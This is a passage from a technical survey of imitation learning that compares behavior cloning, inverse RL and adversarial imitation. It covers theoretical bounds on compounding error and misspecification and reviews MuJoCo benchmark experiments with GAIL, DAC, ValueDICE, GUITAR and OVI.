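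They suggest that noise in the expert's actions can give interactive learning an advantage over learning from recordings alone. In their model, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner tries to match the good policy. If it has only recordings, the number it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps in each recording, even if it knows the noise distribution exactly. At a noise rate of 5% and a length of 100 steps, only 0.6% of recordings contain no noisy step, and the factor is about 170. At 200 steps, it is over 28,000. If the learner can query the noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with H.

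This is a strong argument for expert queries, but it doesn't apply to inverse RL on a fixed set of recordings, because a discriminator trained on noisy recordings rewards the learner for resembling the noisy expert.

### Missing the expert or the minimum

The policy class also has to contain the expert. Without that assumption, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that log-loss cloning's error relative to that of the best policy in the class can grow with H, even with unlimited data.

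Training also has to get close to the minimum loss. If the summed log loss per run ends up ε above the minimum, Foster and colleagues' bound rises by an amount proportional to Rε. An excess log loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, which is enough to make the bound useless, so the theorem requires more accurate optimisation per step as tasks get longer. The penalty when counting mistakes is also proportional to R times the excess per run. Foster and colleagues contrast the two because an excess of ε mistakes can carry a penalty of RHε, but the extra H appears because they define ε for mistakes as an average per step and ε for log loss as a total over the run.

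### Continuous actions

All these bounds depend on the learner taking exactly the expert's action at every step of most runs, which is unrealistic when the action is a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives an example in which a learner sees N exact values of an unknown function whose slope is never steeper than 1. It can predict the function elsewhere with a typical error of about 1/N, but in the worst case its prediction is almost never exactly right. By the strict definition of disagreement, p is then 1, so the bound on the gap is R, the entire reward.

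The paper's exponential lower bound holds even in systems where small deviations die out, both under the expert's control and without any control. On some such tasks, if a smooth policy has the same amount of randomness in every state, its error when deployed is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

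The proof uses two worlds that produce identical recordings but require opposite corrections. In a simplified version, a sideways deviation x becomes 1.1x + u at the next step in one world and −1.1x + u in the other, where u is the learner's correction. If the learner sets u = kx, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 + k in one world and by −1.1 + k in the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. The learner can't use the recordings to choose k because the expert never deviates sideways.

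The simplified system is unstable without control. In the full construction, both worlds are stable without control, but one is stable only because its sideways and forward motion are linked. Accurately copying the expert's recorded actions cancels this link and makes that world unstable. Any sideways correction strong enough to restore its stability makes the other world unstable. In simulations of this construction, the cloned policy's rollouts got worse during training while its validation loss improved, and random actions did better than any learned policy.

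If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and no choice of policy avoids it. Both results apply to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse RL without rollouts and offline RL that knows the reward. They therefore support adding interaction, not replacing log loss with a discriminator on the same data. In the simplified example, the learner could tell which world it is in from a single rollout with a sideways deviation.

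In the stable case, more complex policies can also help. A policy with memory can infer the right correction from the effect of its previous one. A policy can also use action chunking, choosing several actions at once without observing the state between them, which gives a stable system time to settle. In the simulations, chunking avoided the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking alongside demonstrations collected by deliberately exploring beyond the expert's usual path.

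*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examines rounding actions to a finite grid, which makes exact agreement possible again. However, the rounding introduces small errors that can also grow exponentially in the worst case. Errors do not always grow this way in practice. Foster and colleagues saw no significant increase in loss with the horizon on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so they avoid this problem.

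## What remains of the case when the model cannot represent the expert

Cloning's linear bound assumes that the policy class contains the expert, but often it doesn't. For example, a small language model can't reproduce all of a larger one's probabilities, and a robot can't move exactly as a person does. When the learner is misspecified in this way, cloning can do far worse than the best policy in the class, even with unlimited demonstrations. This restores some of the case for interaction, but the strongest recent result requires an expert the learner can query, which inverse RL doesn't have.

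### Comparing the learner with the best model available

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy in its own class. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C × (smallest D² of any policy in the class) + (an error that vanishes with more recordings),

where D² is again the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole runs. The multiplier C is the approximation factor. If C is 1, a learner with enough data is as close to the expert as its class allows. If the class contains the expert, the smallest distance is 0 and C makes no difference.

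For cloning with log loss, C is of order H log W, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate's. If every candidate gives every token a probability of at least 1/1,000, log W is at most about 6.9.

With a deterministic expert, the imitation gap is at most proportional to D² times the largest total reward. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the gap can reach the order of H² log W times the smallest distance. The growth is quadratic in H again because the total reward contributes one factor of H and C contributes the other.

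### How log loss selects the wrong model

A small example, simplified from one in the paper, shows where the second factor comes from. Suppose a teacher model has one fixed answer of 100 tokens to every prompt. One prompt in 1,000 is in Welsh and the rest are in English. The training program has to choose between two students:

- Student A copies the teacher exactly in English. In Welsh, it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 0.1.
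- Student B copies the teacher exactly in Welsh. In English, it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time and then continues as the teacher would have.

If a single wrong token spoils an answer, A spoils 0.1% of its answers and B spoils 20%. But B has the lower average log loss per answer:

A: 0.001 × 100 × log 10 = 0.230

B: 0.999 × log(1/0.8) = 0.223.

Cloning therefore selects B, whose D² from the teacher is about 105 times A's. These figures are averages over the true mix of prompts, so collecting more recordings only makes it more certain that cloning will select B.

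One wrong token spoils a Welsh answer from A, but each of the other 99 tokens adds another 2.3 to the log loss. The longer the answers, the worse a student can be in English and still have a lower log loss than A. It can get the first English token wrong up to 11% of the time when answers are 50 tokens long, 21% at 100 tokens and 37% at 200. If A gave even one of the teacher's Welsh tokens a probability of zero, its log loss would be infinite, almost any rival would beat it, and no finite C would cover the case.

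When the teacher is a language model, the engineer can also record the probability the teacher gave to each token. Rohatgi and colleagues use these probabilities to smooth the loss, replacing the student's probability π with (1 − λ)π + λπ_E, where π_E is the teacher's probability and λ is 1/(H²N) for N recordings. With 100 tokens and 20,000 recordings, one token can then add at most about 19 more to the student's log loss than to the teacher's. This removes W from the bound, but the factor of H remains, and the smoothed loss would still select B.

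### The limit of judging one token at a time

A different loss for each token would not help much either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C must be at least of order H for any method that fixes the rule for each step in turn, even if it is given the expert's exact policy up to that step. The bound covers every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses, provided each step has its own rule.

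They derive the result from what they call a consistency game. A simple one might have 1,024 equally common kinds of prompt. At each of ten tokens, the student has to get at least one kind wrong, and it can get only one wrong if it picks that kind from the token's list. The first list has 512 kinds and each later list contains half of the one before, so exactly one kind is on all ten. The best student gets that kind wrong at every token and fails on 1 prompt in 1,024.

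Training a student one token at a time doesn't take the later lists into account. At each new token, there is an even chance that the kind it has given up is no longer listed, and the student then has to give up another. On average, it ends up failing on 5.5 kinds, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

The theorem also covers Forward, an early algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that trains one policy per step on the expert's actions in states its earlier policies reached. Expert queries alone therefore don't remove the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods that revise all the steps together can remove it.

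They also acknowledge a weakness in their construction, where the best policy's distance from the expert is only 2^(−H). At 100 tokens, even 100 times this distance is below 10⁻²⁸, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show a measurable loss. The Welsh example has errors of a realistic size but concerns only log loss.

### Scoring whole runs instead

The remedy in principle is to limit how much a single run can count. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statisticians Baraud and Birgé, compares candidates in pairs. For candidates π and π′ and each recorded run, it computes

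x = P_π(run)/P_π′(run) and τ(x) = (1 − √x)/(1 + √x).

As with log loss, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the score τ can be computed from the recordings alone. It lies between −1 and 1, and a low score favours π. The estimator averages τ over the recordings for each comparison between candidates and selects the candidate whose highest average is lowest.

A spoiled answer counts once, regardless of its length. Comparing A with B gives a score of almost 1 on each Welsh prompt, and together these prompts add 0.001 to the average. The score on English prompts is −0.056, so the average is about −0.055 and A wins.

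With this estimator, C doesn't depend on H. Its value in the proof is 68, and since D² never exceeds 2, the guarantee is informative only if the best candidate's D² is below about 0.03. Still, the ρ-estimator plays one policy against another, much like adversarial imitation, while using only recordings. The growth of C with H is therefore not in itself a reason to collect rollouts.

Comparing every pair of candidates is computationally infeasible when the candidates are all the possible weights of a network, though it is easy when there are only two. Gradient descent is little help, because if the student assigns a recorded run 10⁻³⁰ times the probability that a rival does, τ is so close to 1 that a small change in the weights barely moves it. Log loss still has a useful gradient in that case because it is unbounded.

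The estimator is practical for choosing among a few trained models. Rohatgi and colleagues train several students with log loss on separate shares of the recordings, then use the ρ-estimator to choose among them on held-out recordings. This protects against an unlucky sample with little extra overhead, but C is still of order H log W.

To test whether a faster algorithm could exist, they study a class of models whose next-token probabilities are a softmax of a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles a language model that trains only its last layer. Minimising log loss is easy in this class, but they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows substantially more slowly than every power of H if a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as it seems. In that problem, each example is a string of bits, labelled by whether a hidden subset of positions contains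 an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to predict the correct ones.

This result does not rule out a factor of √H. For a vocabulary of two symbols, the paper gives an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and achieves a factor of order H/K. With 1,000 tokens and blocks of 10, the factor is of order 100 instead of 1,000. The computation required grows faster than exponentially with K, so the blocks have to be short. The hardness proof doesn't apply to a learner that has access to the teacher's probabilities, as a student in distillation often does.

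### When inverse RL copes without an expert in the class

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a linear bound for a learner that knows the dynamics, but their algorithm compares every pair of policies, so it has the same practical drawback as the ρ-estimator.

Jia and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that some further assumption is unavoidable. For any horizon H, there are tasks with up to 2^H candidate policies, none of them the expert, on which a learner needs about as many queries as there are candidates to come within 1/4 of the best candidate. This holds even if the expert answers each query with the exact value of an action. At H = 30, that could mean about a billion queries.

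The assumption that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add concerns improvements and not actions. The advantage A(s,a) is the extra reward from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy, if that policy takes over afterwards. They measure how much of the possible improvement on the expert's states lies beyond the learner's class:

ε_Π = max over π and r of: E[max over a of A(s,a)] − max over π′ in the class of E[average of A(s,a) over π′'s choices].

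Both expectations are over the expert's states, π is the current policy, and r is any candidate reward. The term ε_Π, called the reward-agnostic policy completeness error, can be small even when the learner can't copy the expert, provided the learner has other actions that are nearly as good.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, trains a policy by RL on a discriminator's reward and starts its practice runs from recorded states, as FILTER does. With unlimited demonstrations, its gap is at most of order

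Hε_Π + H²ε + (a term that shrinks with more rounds),

where ε is the error of the RL step. The engineer can make the second term linear by training the policy until ε is about 1/H. More training does nothing to the first term.

The paper's conclusion that GUITAR avoids quadratic growth holds only if ε_Π stays small as the task gets longer. On the cliff walk, ε_Π grows. Suppose the learner's only policy falls on one step in 1,000, and the only candidate reward is for staying on the path. Then ε_Π is 0.049 for a walk of 100 steps and 0.094 for 200 steps, because a fall loses more reward when there is further to go. Multiplying by H gives 4.9 and 18.8, the same nearly quadratic losses as before. If the learner could step straight back onto the path, ε_Π would be 0.001 at either length. The paper's formal condition is only that ε_Π stays below some constant. Since the gap can never exceed H,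 the bound is informative only if that constant is less than 1.

Misspecification also changes which states the learner should start from in training. If the learner can't reach the expert's states, training there wastes effort and may harm its behaviour elsewhere. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend starting from states that the best policy in the learner's class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but older recordings of a similar robot may cover many of the same states, even if that robot performed worse than the expert.

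GUITAR was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route and the learner had to find another way round. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it, while FILTER and a method that always began at the normal start failed. In a second version, the learner ran out of time before the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. However, GUITAR's starting states came from data generated by the best policy the learner could follow, so the experiment shows how much ideal starting states can help. A real project would have to use worse ones.

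### Learning the expert's values by asking

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner can represent the expert's value function, Q^expert, but not necessarily the expert's policy.

The value function can be much simpler than the policy. A driver might choose between two equally good routes based on the weather, the radio and the day of the week. A cloned policy would have to learn this pattern, while the value function only has to record that the routes are equally good. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the expert's choices depend on irrelevant details of what it observes. Any policy class that covers every expert in the family must be exponentially large, but the same two-dimensional class of value functions works for all of them.

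Their algorithm, OVI, minimises the on-policy value formula for the imitation gap. It doesn't know Q^expert, so it guards against every candidate value function in its class. It trains a separate policy for each step, from first to last:

1. Run the policies already trained for the earlier steps, and record the states they reach.
2. Ask the expert for its action in each of those states.
3. Start with a policy for this step that picks every action equally often.
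4. Find the candidate Q that most favours the expert's actions over the current policy's.
5. Multiply each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, then use the average of the resulting policies.

The states at a given step depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed, so OVI can reuse the same states and expert answers throughout steps 4 to 6. If it trained all the steps together, every update would change the states that later steps learn from.

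Suppose a state has three actions worth 1, 1 and 0, and the expert always takes the first. If the class contains only the correct value function, three updates with η = 1 raise the probabilities of the two good actions to 49% each and cut the bad one to 2%. The learner then disagrees with the expert about half the time but loses only 0.02.

To bring the imitation gap down to ε, OVI needs on the order of

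H⁵R⁴ × log A × log M / ε⁴

expert queries, up to logarithmic factors. R is the largest total reward, A is the number of actions and M is the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. But with H = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁴ even before the logarithms. A variant cuts the queries to the order of H³R² log M/ε², or 10⁸ in this example, though it still needs as many rollouts as before. Viano and colleagues don't know whether such a steep dependence on the horizon is necessary. The theorem is better evidence that a simpler target can suffice than that OVI is economical.

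### What fixed demonstrations leave out

The queries are essential to this result. In a simple example, a traveller goes left or right and then chooses an action. On the left road, action a earns 1 in both of two possible worlds. On the right road, a earns 1 in one world and b earns 1 in the other. The expert knows which world it is in but always goes left and takes a, so the recordings from the two worlds are identical.

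Both roads are worth 1 to the expert, because it would choose correctly on either. A policy computed from these values alone has to treat the roads equally, so it takes the right-hand one half the time. In at least one of the worlds, it then picks the wrong action on that road at least half the time, so it loses 1/4 or more on average. Viano and colleagues prove a loss of this size for a task with three states, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. The result covers many ways of turning values into actions, including the one used in IQ-Learn.

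Cloning has no difficulty here, because it learns to go left. The failure requires a learner that can represent the expert's values but not the expert's preference between equally valuable actions. Viano and colleagues also prove a broader result that covers every method limited to recordings, including cloning. If the learner may assume only that its class contains the expert's value function, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow in proportion to the number of states. By contrast, asking the expert once on the right road would reveal which world the traveller is in.

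Ordinary inverse RL can't ask that question, and rollouts on the right road don't answer it, because the recordings don't cover that road. Viano and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows the true reward exactly can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, on a task with only two steps. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. (This second result doesn't apply to text, where the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token.)

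The theory therefore strengthens the case for training a student model on a teacher's answers about the student's own output much more than the case for inverse RL on a fixed set of human demonstrations. When a language model's final answer is either right or wrong, Q^expert is the probability that the teacher would reach a right answer from the current point. OVI could use estimates of this probability to improve the student one token at a time, without searching through all possible answers. Viano and colleagues have not tested this on a language model.

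### The network-width experiment

Viano and colleagues' main experiment uses four small control tasks from the standard Gymnasium collection, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners' networks also have two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units each. Cloning and SPOIL, an earlier method that learns values from recordings, used ten expert runs. DAgger and OVI used ten rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own runs. They repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

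At the full width of 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Their scores fell as the learners got narrower, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so neither expert queries nor learned values were enough on their own. The theory predicts this pattern, and with 50 seeds it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment's version of OVI used one policy for all steps, which the proof doesn't cover, and the tasks are far simpler than writing code or driving.

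In a separate artificial task, OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, but the distribution of its runs came no closer to the expert's. That is fine if the value function covers everything the developer cares about. A developer who also wants the expert's tone or caution would need value functions that include them.

### From theorems to trained networks

The theorems describe the best policy in a class or the exact minimum of a loss, and training a network may find neither. When a narrow student does badly, its class may contain no better policy, or gradient descent may have missed one. The width experiment can't separate these two explanations, because narrow networks may also be harder to train.

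The distances in the theorems can also be too large to be useful. Suppose a student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's by a squared Hellinger distance of just 0.01 at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, the distance between their complete answers is about 1.99, almost the maximum of 2. Even a perfect approximation factor of 1 would then guarantee nothing, although the student might still be useful. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this measure of misspecification suits language model pretraining.

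The proofs are more useful for predicting which changes could help. If log loss has selected the wrong student, as in the Welsh example, more demonstrations of the same kind will not change which student it selects. Using a larger student might help, as might having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. Researchers can vary each of these separately and measure the effect on increasingly long tasks.

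## Experiments in simulated control

Simulated robots and games suit this kind of comparison because the experimenter knows the true reward. Experimenters usually train an expert by RL on that reward, record some of its runs and give the learner only the recordings. They then score the learner using the hidden reward. Most of the experiments below use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with bodies that earn points for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid is a human figure with 17 controls.

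### GAIL's comparison with cloning

Ho and Ermon ran GAIL and behavioral cloning on nine tasks, using policy networks of the same size. The table shows results for the six MuJoCo tasks, scaled so that a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Fewest demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Most demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 101 | 25 | 84 | 108 |
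| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 101 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 73 | 25 | 24 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | 76 | 25 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 107 | 240 | 59 | 108 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | −61 | 18 | 98 | 89 |

With four demonstrations, cloning did no better than random actions on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, while GAIL matched the expert on two of them. GAIL also beat cloning on three small, classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Cloning did better on Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's four-demonstration score there from −61 to 28, still far below cloning's 82.

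To get these results, GAIL needed 25 million simulator steps for each of the running and walking robots except Humanoid, which took 75 million. Cloning needed no simulator steps for training.

The type of discriminator mattered as well. Ho and Ermon also tried matching the averages of a fixed set of features, as Abbeel and Ng had done. This method equalled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations but did worse than random actions on Ant at every data set size.

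Some individual scores are hard to trust. On Walker, cloning scored 0 with 4 demonstrations, 89 with 11, 19 with 18 and 24 with 25, and the extra data probably did not cause the drop. Ho and Ermon averaged the Reacher and classic-task scores over seven trained policies. They mention no repeats for the larger robots, so each of those scores may come from a single policy that happened to train well or badly. But the gaps with four demonstrations are too large and consistent for chance in training to explain all of them.

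### Thinned demonstrations

Each demonstration in these experiments had only about 50 state-action pairs, although a full run on the larger robots can last 1,000 steps, because Ho and Ermon kept only every 20th step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the same set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explain that this subsampling is meant to make imitation harder. They add that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete runs.

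Each thinned demonstration contains only 50 pairs, so four contain 200. When cloning scored 95 on Hopper with 25 demonstrations, it used 1,250 pairs, slightly more than one complete run contains, though they were spread over 25 runs.

Subsampling the demonstrations also handicaps cloning much more than matching. A discriminator classifies each state-action pair separately, so it needs only a representative sample of the expert's behaviour. Because a running gait repeats, every 20th timestep is a fairly good sample. A cloned policy must generalise to the 19 states between recorded timesteps, and an error there takes it away from the expert's path. Reacher, the one task where cloning had the advantage, fits this explanation, since its runs last only 50 timesteps and its demonstrations were therefore probably complete.

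Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, tested cloning on MuJoCo tasks with one complete demonstration. With slight weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert. They attribute this to the simulator, which is almost deterministic and starts every run in nearly the same position. A learner that starts where the expert started and copies it exactly reaches only states in the demonstration. With deterministic transitions and a finite number of states S, the worst-case loss for cloning on N demonstrations is of order SH/N instead of SH²/N. The factor S remains only because runs may start in different states.

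The theorem doesn't quite cover robots with continuous joint angles. One demonstration was enough in these tasks, so small deviations must also have stayed small.

Thinned data can still be a reasonable test because, as Li and colleagues note, recordings with gaps are common in practice. But results from thinned data show how well the methods handle gaps, not how well they learn from a small number of ordinary demonstrations.

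### Where ValueDICE's advantage came from

Experiments with ValueDICE by Kostrikov and colleagues appeared to show that occupancy matching beats cloning even without rollouts. Cloning usually failed with very little data, though it recovered the expert's performance with ten demonstrations. Li and colleagues reproduced ValueDICE's advantage with one complete demonstration, then looked for its cause.

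Li and colleagues found that the cloned policies did well early in training and then got worse because they overfit. ValueDICE's code guards against overfitting with a penalty that keeps the network's weight matrices close to orthogonal, and ValueDICE performed poorly when they removed it. Once they added weight decay to cloning, the two methods performed about equally well. In the original comparison, the cloned policy also learned how random its actions should be, using the same hidden layers that chose the actions, and they found that this hurt cloning considerably.

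They also tried ValueDICE with a discount factor of zero, so that it ignored everything after the current step. This version could still beat cloning trained without weight decay. They prove that, with this discount factor and a finite number of states, the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions to ValueDICE's objective. They also consider a simpler matching method, which minimises the total absolute difference between occupancies. With one demonstration and no rollouts, the cloned policy is its only optimal solution.

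ValueDICE failed when given ten demonstrations thinned to leave gaps, even with access to the simulator for rollouts. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an adversarial method that reuses old rollouts, still worked. Both methods aim to match occupancy, so Li and colleagues suspect that ValueDICE failed because of an optimisation problem. DAC trains its value estimates towards those of a slowly updated copy of the network, which helps to keep the estimates from diverging, and ValueDICE has no such copy. This conjecture is plausible, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

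### Rewards for staying alive

Besides thinning, early termination also favoured GAIL in these benchmarks. A run on Hopper, Walker, Ant or Humanoid ends as soon as the robot falls over, and GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. The learner therefore earns more reward by staying upright, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured how well a learner could do with a constant reward by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5. Every step then earned 0.69, and the demonstrations had no influence. On Hopper the learner still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved.

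This casts doubt on some of GAIL's lead over cloning, but it can't explain all of it. GAIL reached the expert's full score on Hopper, not a third of it. HalfCheetah runs all have the same length, so surviving gives no advantage there, yet GAIL with four demonstrations scored 101 against −4 for cloning.

The same reward does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Suppose an expert drives from the road to the entrance of a car park and then into a space, where the run ends. A learner drives to the entrance, goes back to the road, returns to the entrance and only then parks. The best discriminator for telling these two apart outputs 0.5 for driving to the entrance, 2/3 for parking and 0 for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards are

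expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 = 2.44.

The discriminator has correctly identified the step back as one the expert never takes. The detour still pays because it lets the learner collect the reward for reaching the entrance twice. (The example is adapted from one by Kostrikov and colleagues.)

Using log D as the reward causes the opposite problem, because it is always negative and the learner does best by ending the run. The reward log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily classifies the learner's steps correctly, so most rewards are negative and the learner may still do best by falling over to end the run.

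DAC corrects the bias by adding a state that stands for "the run has ended" and letting the discriminator score it. This state looks like expert behaviour and earns a reward in tasks where the expert finishes early, but it looks like learner behaviour in tasks where runs end in a fall and the expert never falls. Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, using 600 complete demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets. GAIL's reward without the correction failed completely, while DAC learned the task quickly. Reusing old rollouts also cut the number of simulator steps about tenfold on average across their benchmarks.

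### Half a million trained agents

By 2021, adversarial imitation had many variants, but researchers had rarely compared them under the same conditions. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents with random combinations of settings. Five of their ten tasks used the MuJoCo bodies. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and nail tasks each had two versions, one with human demonstrations and one with demonstrations generated by RL. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, again thinned to every 20th step.

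The score reported for each option is roughly what an engineer could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. It averages performance over all of training, so it favours methods that learn quickly.

The extra state for finished runs was crucial on tasks where runs vary in length. The reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on those tasks, but lost this advantage when the extra state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude, as Kostrikov and colleagues had, that much of the learning came from the reward's bias and not from imitation.

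The choice of whether to rescale the network's inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often had a larger effect than the reward function or the RL algorithm. Rescaling greatly improved performance on some tasks and made it much worse on others, so neither option was safe for every task.

Special techniques for stabilising the discriminator mattered less than their popularity suggested. On the four easiest MuJoCo tasks, adversarial imitation could achieve excellent results without any of them. On harder tasks, dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often worked about as well as penalties designed for adversarial training.

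In the large study, starting GAIL from a cloned policy helped very little on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to make learning significantly faster. The discriminator and the value network start out random, and their early feedback quickly ruins the cloned policy. Adding demonstrations to the data for the RL step also helped only slightly, and on Humanoid a single expert step for every 256 of the learner's own made results significantly worse. Ren and colleagues later built a successful theory around mixing expert and learner data, so the practical benefit probably depends on the rest of the algorithm.

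The study compares versions of adversarial imitation and doesn't establish how well the best one does against well-tuned cloning. It also selected settings by their score under the true reward. The results depend heavily on tuning, but someone who uses imitation because they can't write down the reward has no such score to tune with.

### Human demonstrations

Most control experiments use demonstrations from a trained network, but Orsini and colleagues found that conclusions from these did not always hold for human demonstrations. The reward log D − log(1 − D) was best with RL-generated demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) was better with human ones. Human data also required more regularisation, and worked best with lower learning rates and smaller discriminators that took only states as input.

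People differ from trained networks in ways that could explain this. A person may pause to think, so in the same state they usually do nothing and occasionally make the important move. The people in these recordings also decided when the task was over, whereas every run by the learner lasted exactly 200 steps. The learner may therefore be unable to match the human occupancy, however well it is trained.

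The two rewards correspond to different penalties for a mismatch that the learner can't remove. The first minimises the KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits a state that the expert never does. The second minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit is what helps with human data. But they had only two tasks with human demonstrations, and some of the hammering demonstrations appear to have been failures.

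The source of the demonstrations can matter just as much for cloning. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) describes a robot policy that reached an average success rate of 97.7% after SFT on human demonstrations, but only 56.7% after SFT on synthetic ones, which came from an automatic controller instead of an RL-trained expert. The synthetic demonstrations were evidently harder to learn from, even though all of them were successful and the two data sets had equal numbers of demonstrations and the same source of starting states. The researchers suspected that the synthetic movements were too fast. Limiting them to human speeds raised success on one group of tasks from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human data, so speed explained little of the difference.

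### Cloning on longer tasks

The experiments described so far vary the number of demonstrations rather than the length of the task, so they are at best indirect evidence about compounding. Foster and colleagues varied the task length, or horizon, H. For each value of H, they recorded complete runs by a trained expert and cloned them with a network of the same architecture, so the learner could represent the expert. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

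The two theories of cloning predict different results on this scale. If the raw loss grows quadratically with the horizon H, the share of the expert's reward that the learner loses should grow in proportion to H, by up to ten times between 50 and 500 steps. If the raw loss grows linearly, that share should stay constant.

On Walker, the share of points the learner lost stayed roughly constant from 50 to 500 steps. On BeamRider, an Atari shooting game that the policy plays from the screen image, the share fell. Foster and colleagues suggest that it fell because longer recordings contain more examples. Even when the share is constant, the learner loses ten times as many raw points on a run ten times as long.

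They chose these two tasks because a longer run is not more complicated. Results were less favourable on two other tasks. In a simple driving game, where the car has to avoid obstacles for H steps to reach its goal, the share lost rose slightly with H. In the text task, where a small version of the language model GPT-2 has to close a sequence of round, square and curly brackets in the right order, the share lost clearly rose with H. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which describes the text results as largely independent of the horizon.

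Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the more complex policy that longer bracket sequences require. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew much more with H on the bracket task than on the driving game. The explanation is reasonable, but compounding errors would also make the loss rise. A cleaner test would lengthen a text task without making its rule harder.

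During one training run on Walker with H = 500, the cloned policy's log loss on held-out recordings predicted its reward well. Squared error was a worse predictor, because policies with nearly the same held-out error could earn quite different rewards. Engineers who clone with log loss can therefore use the held-out loss to tune a policy without access to the true reward, at least when the learner can represent the expert. Held-out loss can also mislead, as it did with Spencer and colleagues' car, which learned to copy its own previous action.

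Foster and colleagues' results show that the share of reward lost by behavior cloning need not grow with the length of the task. They tested only cloning, so the results don't show whether distribution matching would have lost less.

### The tasks on which matching wins

Matching has its clearest advantage when demonstrations are few and practice is easy to get. The standard example is GAIL's results with four thinned demonstrations. More recently, MB-AIL scored near expert level on a simulated humanoid, where cloning did very badly. GAIL also fell far short of the expert in that comparison, although Ho and Ermon's version had matched its expert on a humanoid with 80 thinned demonstrations. The simulators and training budgets differed, but the gap suggests that GAIL's early scores may not be typical of the algorithm.

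*SD2AIL* (2025) addresses the shortage of demonstrations by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce extra ones for the discriminator. On Hopper, the generated demonstrations had a similar distribution to the real ones, and the learned reward followed the true reward more closely. The researchers attribute the method's effectiveness to the clearer training signal the extra demonstrations give the discriminator. However, the diffusion model cannot reliably generate expert behavior that is missing from the original recordings.

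In a second group of cases, the learner can't do what the expert does. GUITAR succeeded in one such case, the blocked maze. OVI succeeded in another, with very small networks, but it relied on expert queries, so its success is better evidence for interaction in general than for inverse RL. The standard MuJoCo comparisons provide little evidence about such cases because, as Spencer and colleagues observed, the learner there can usually represent the expert's policy.

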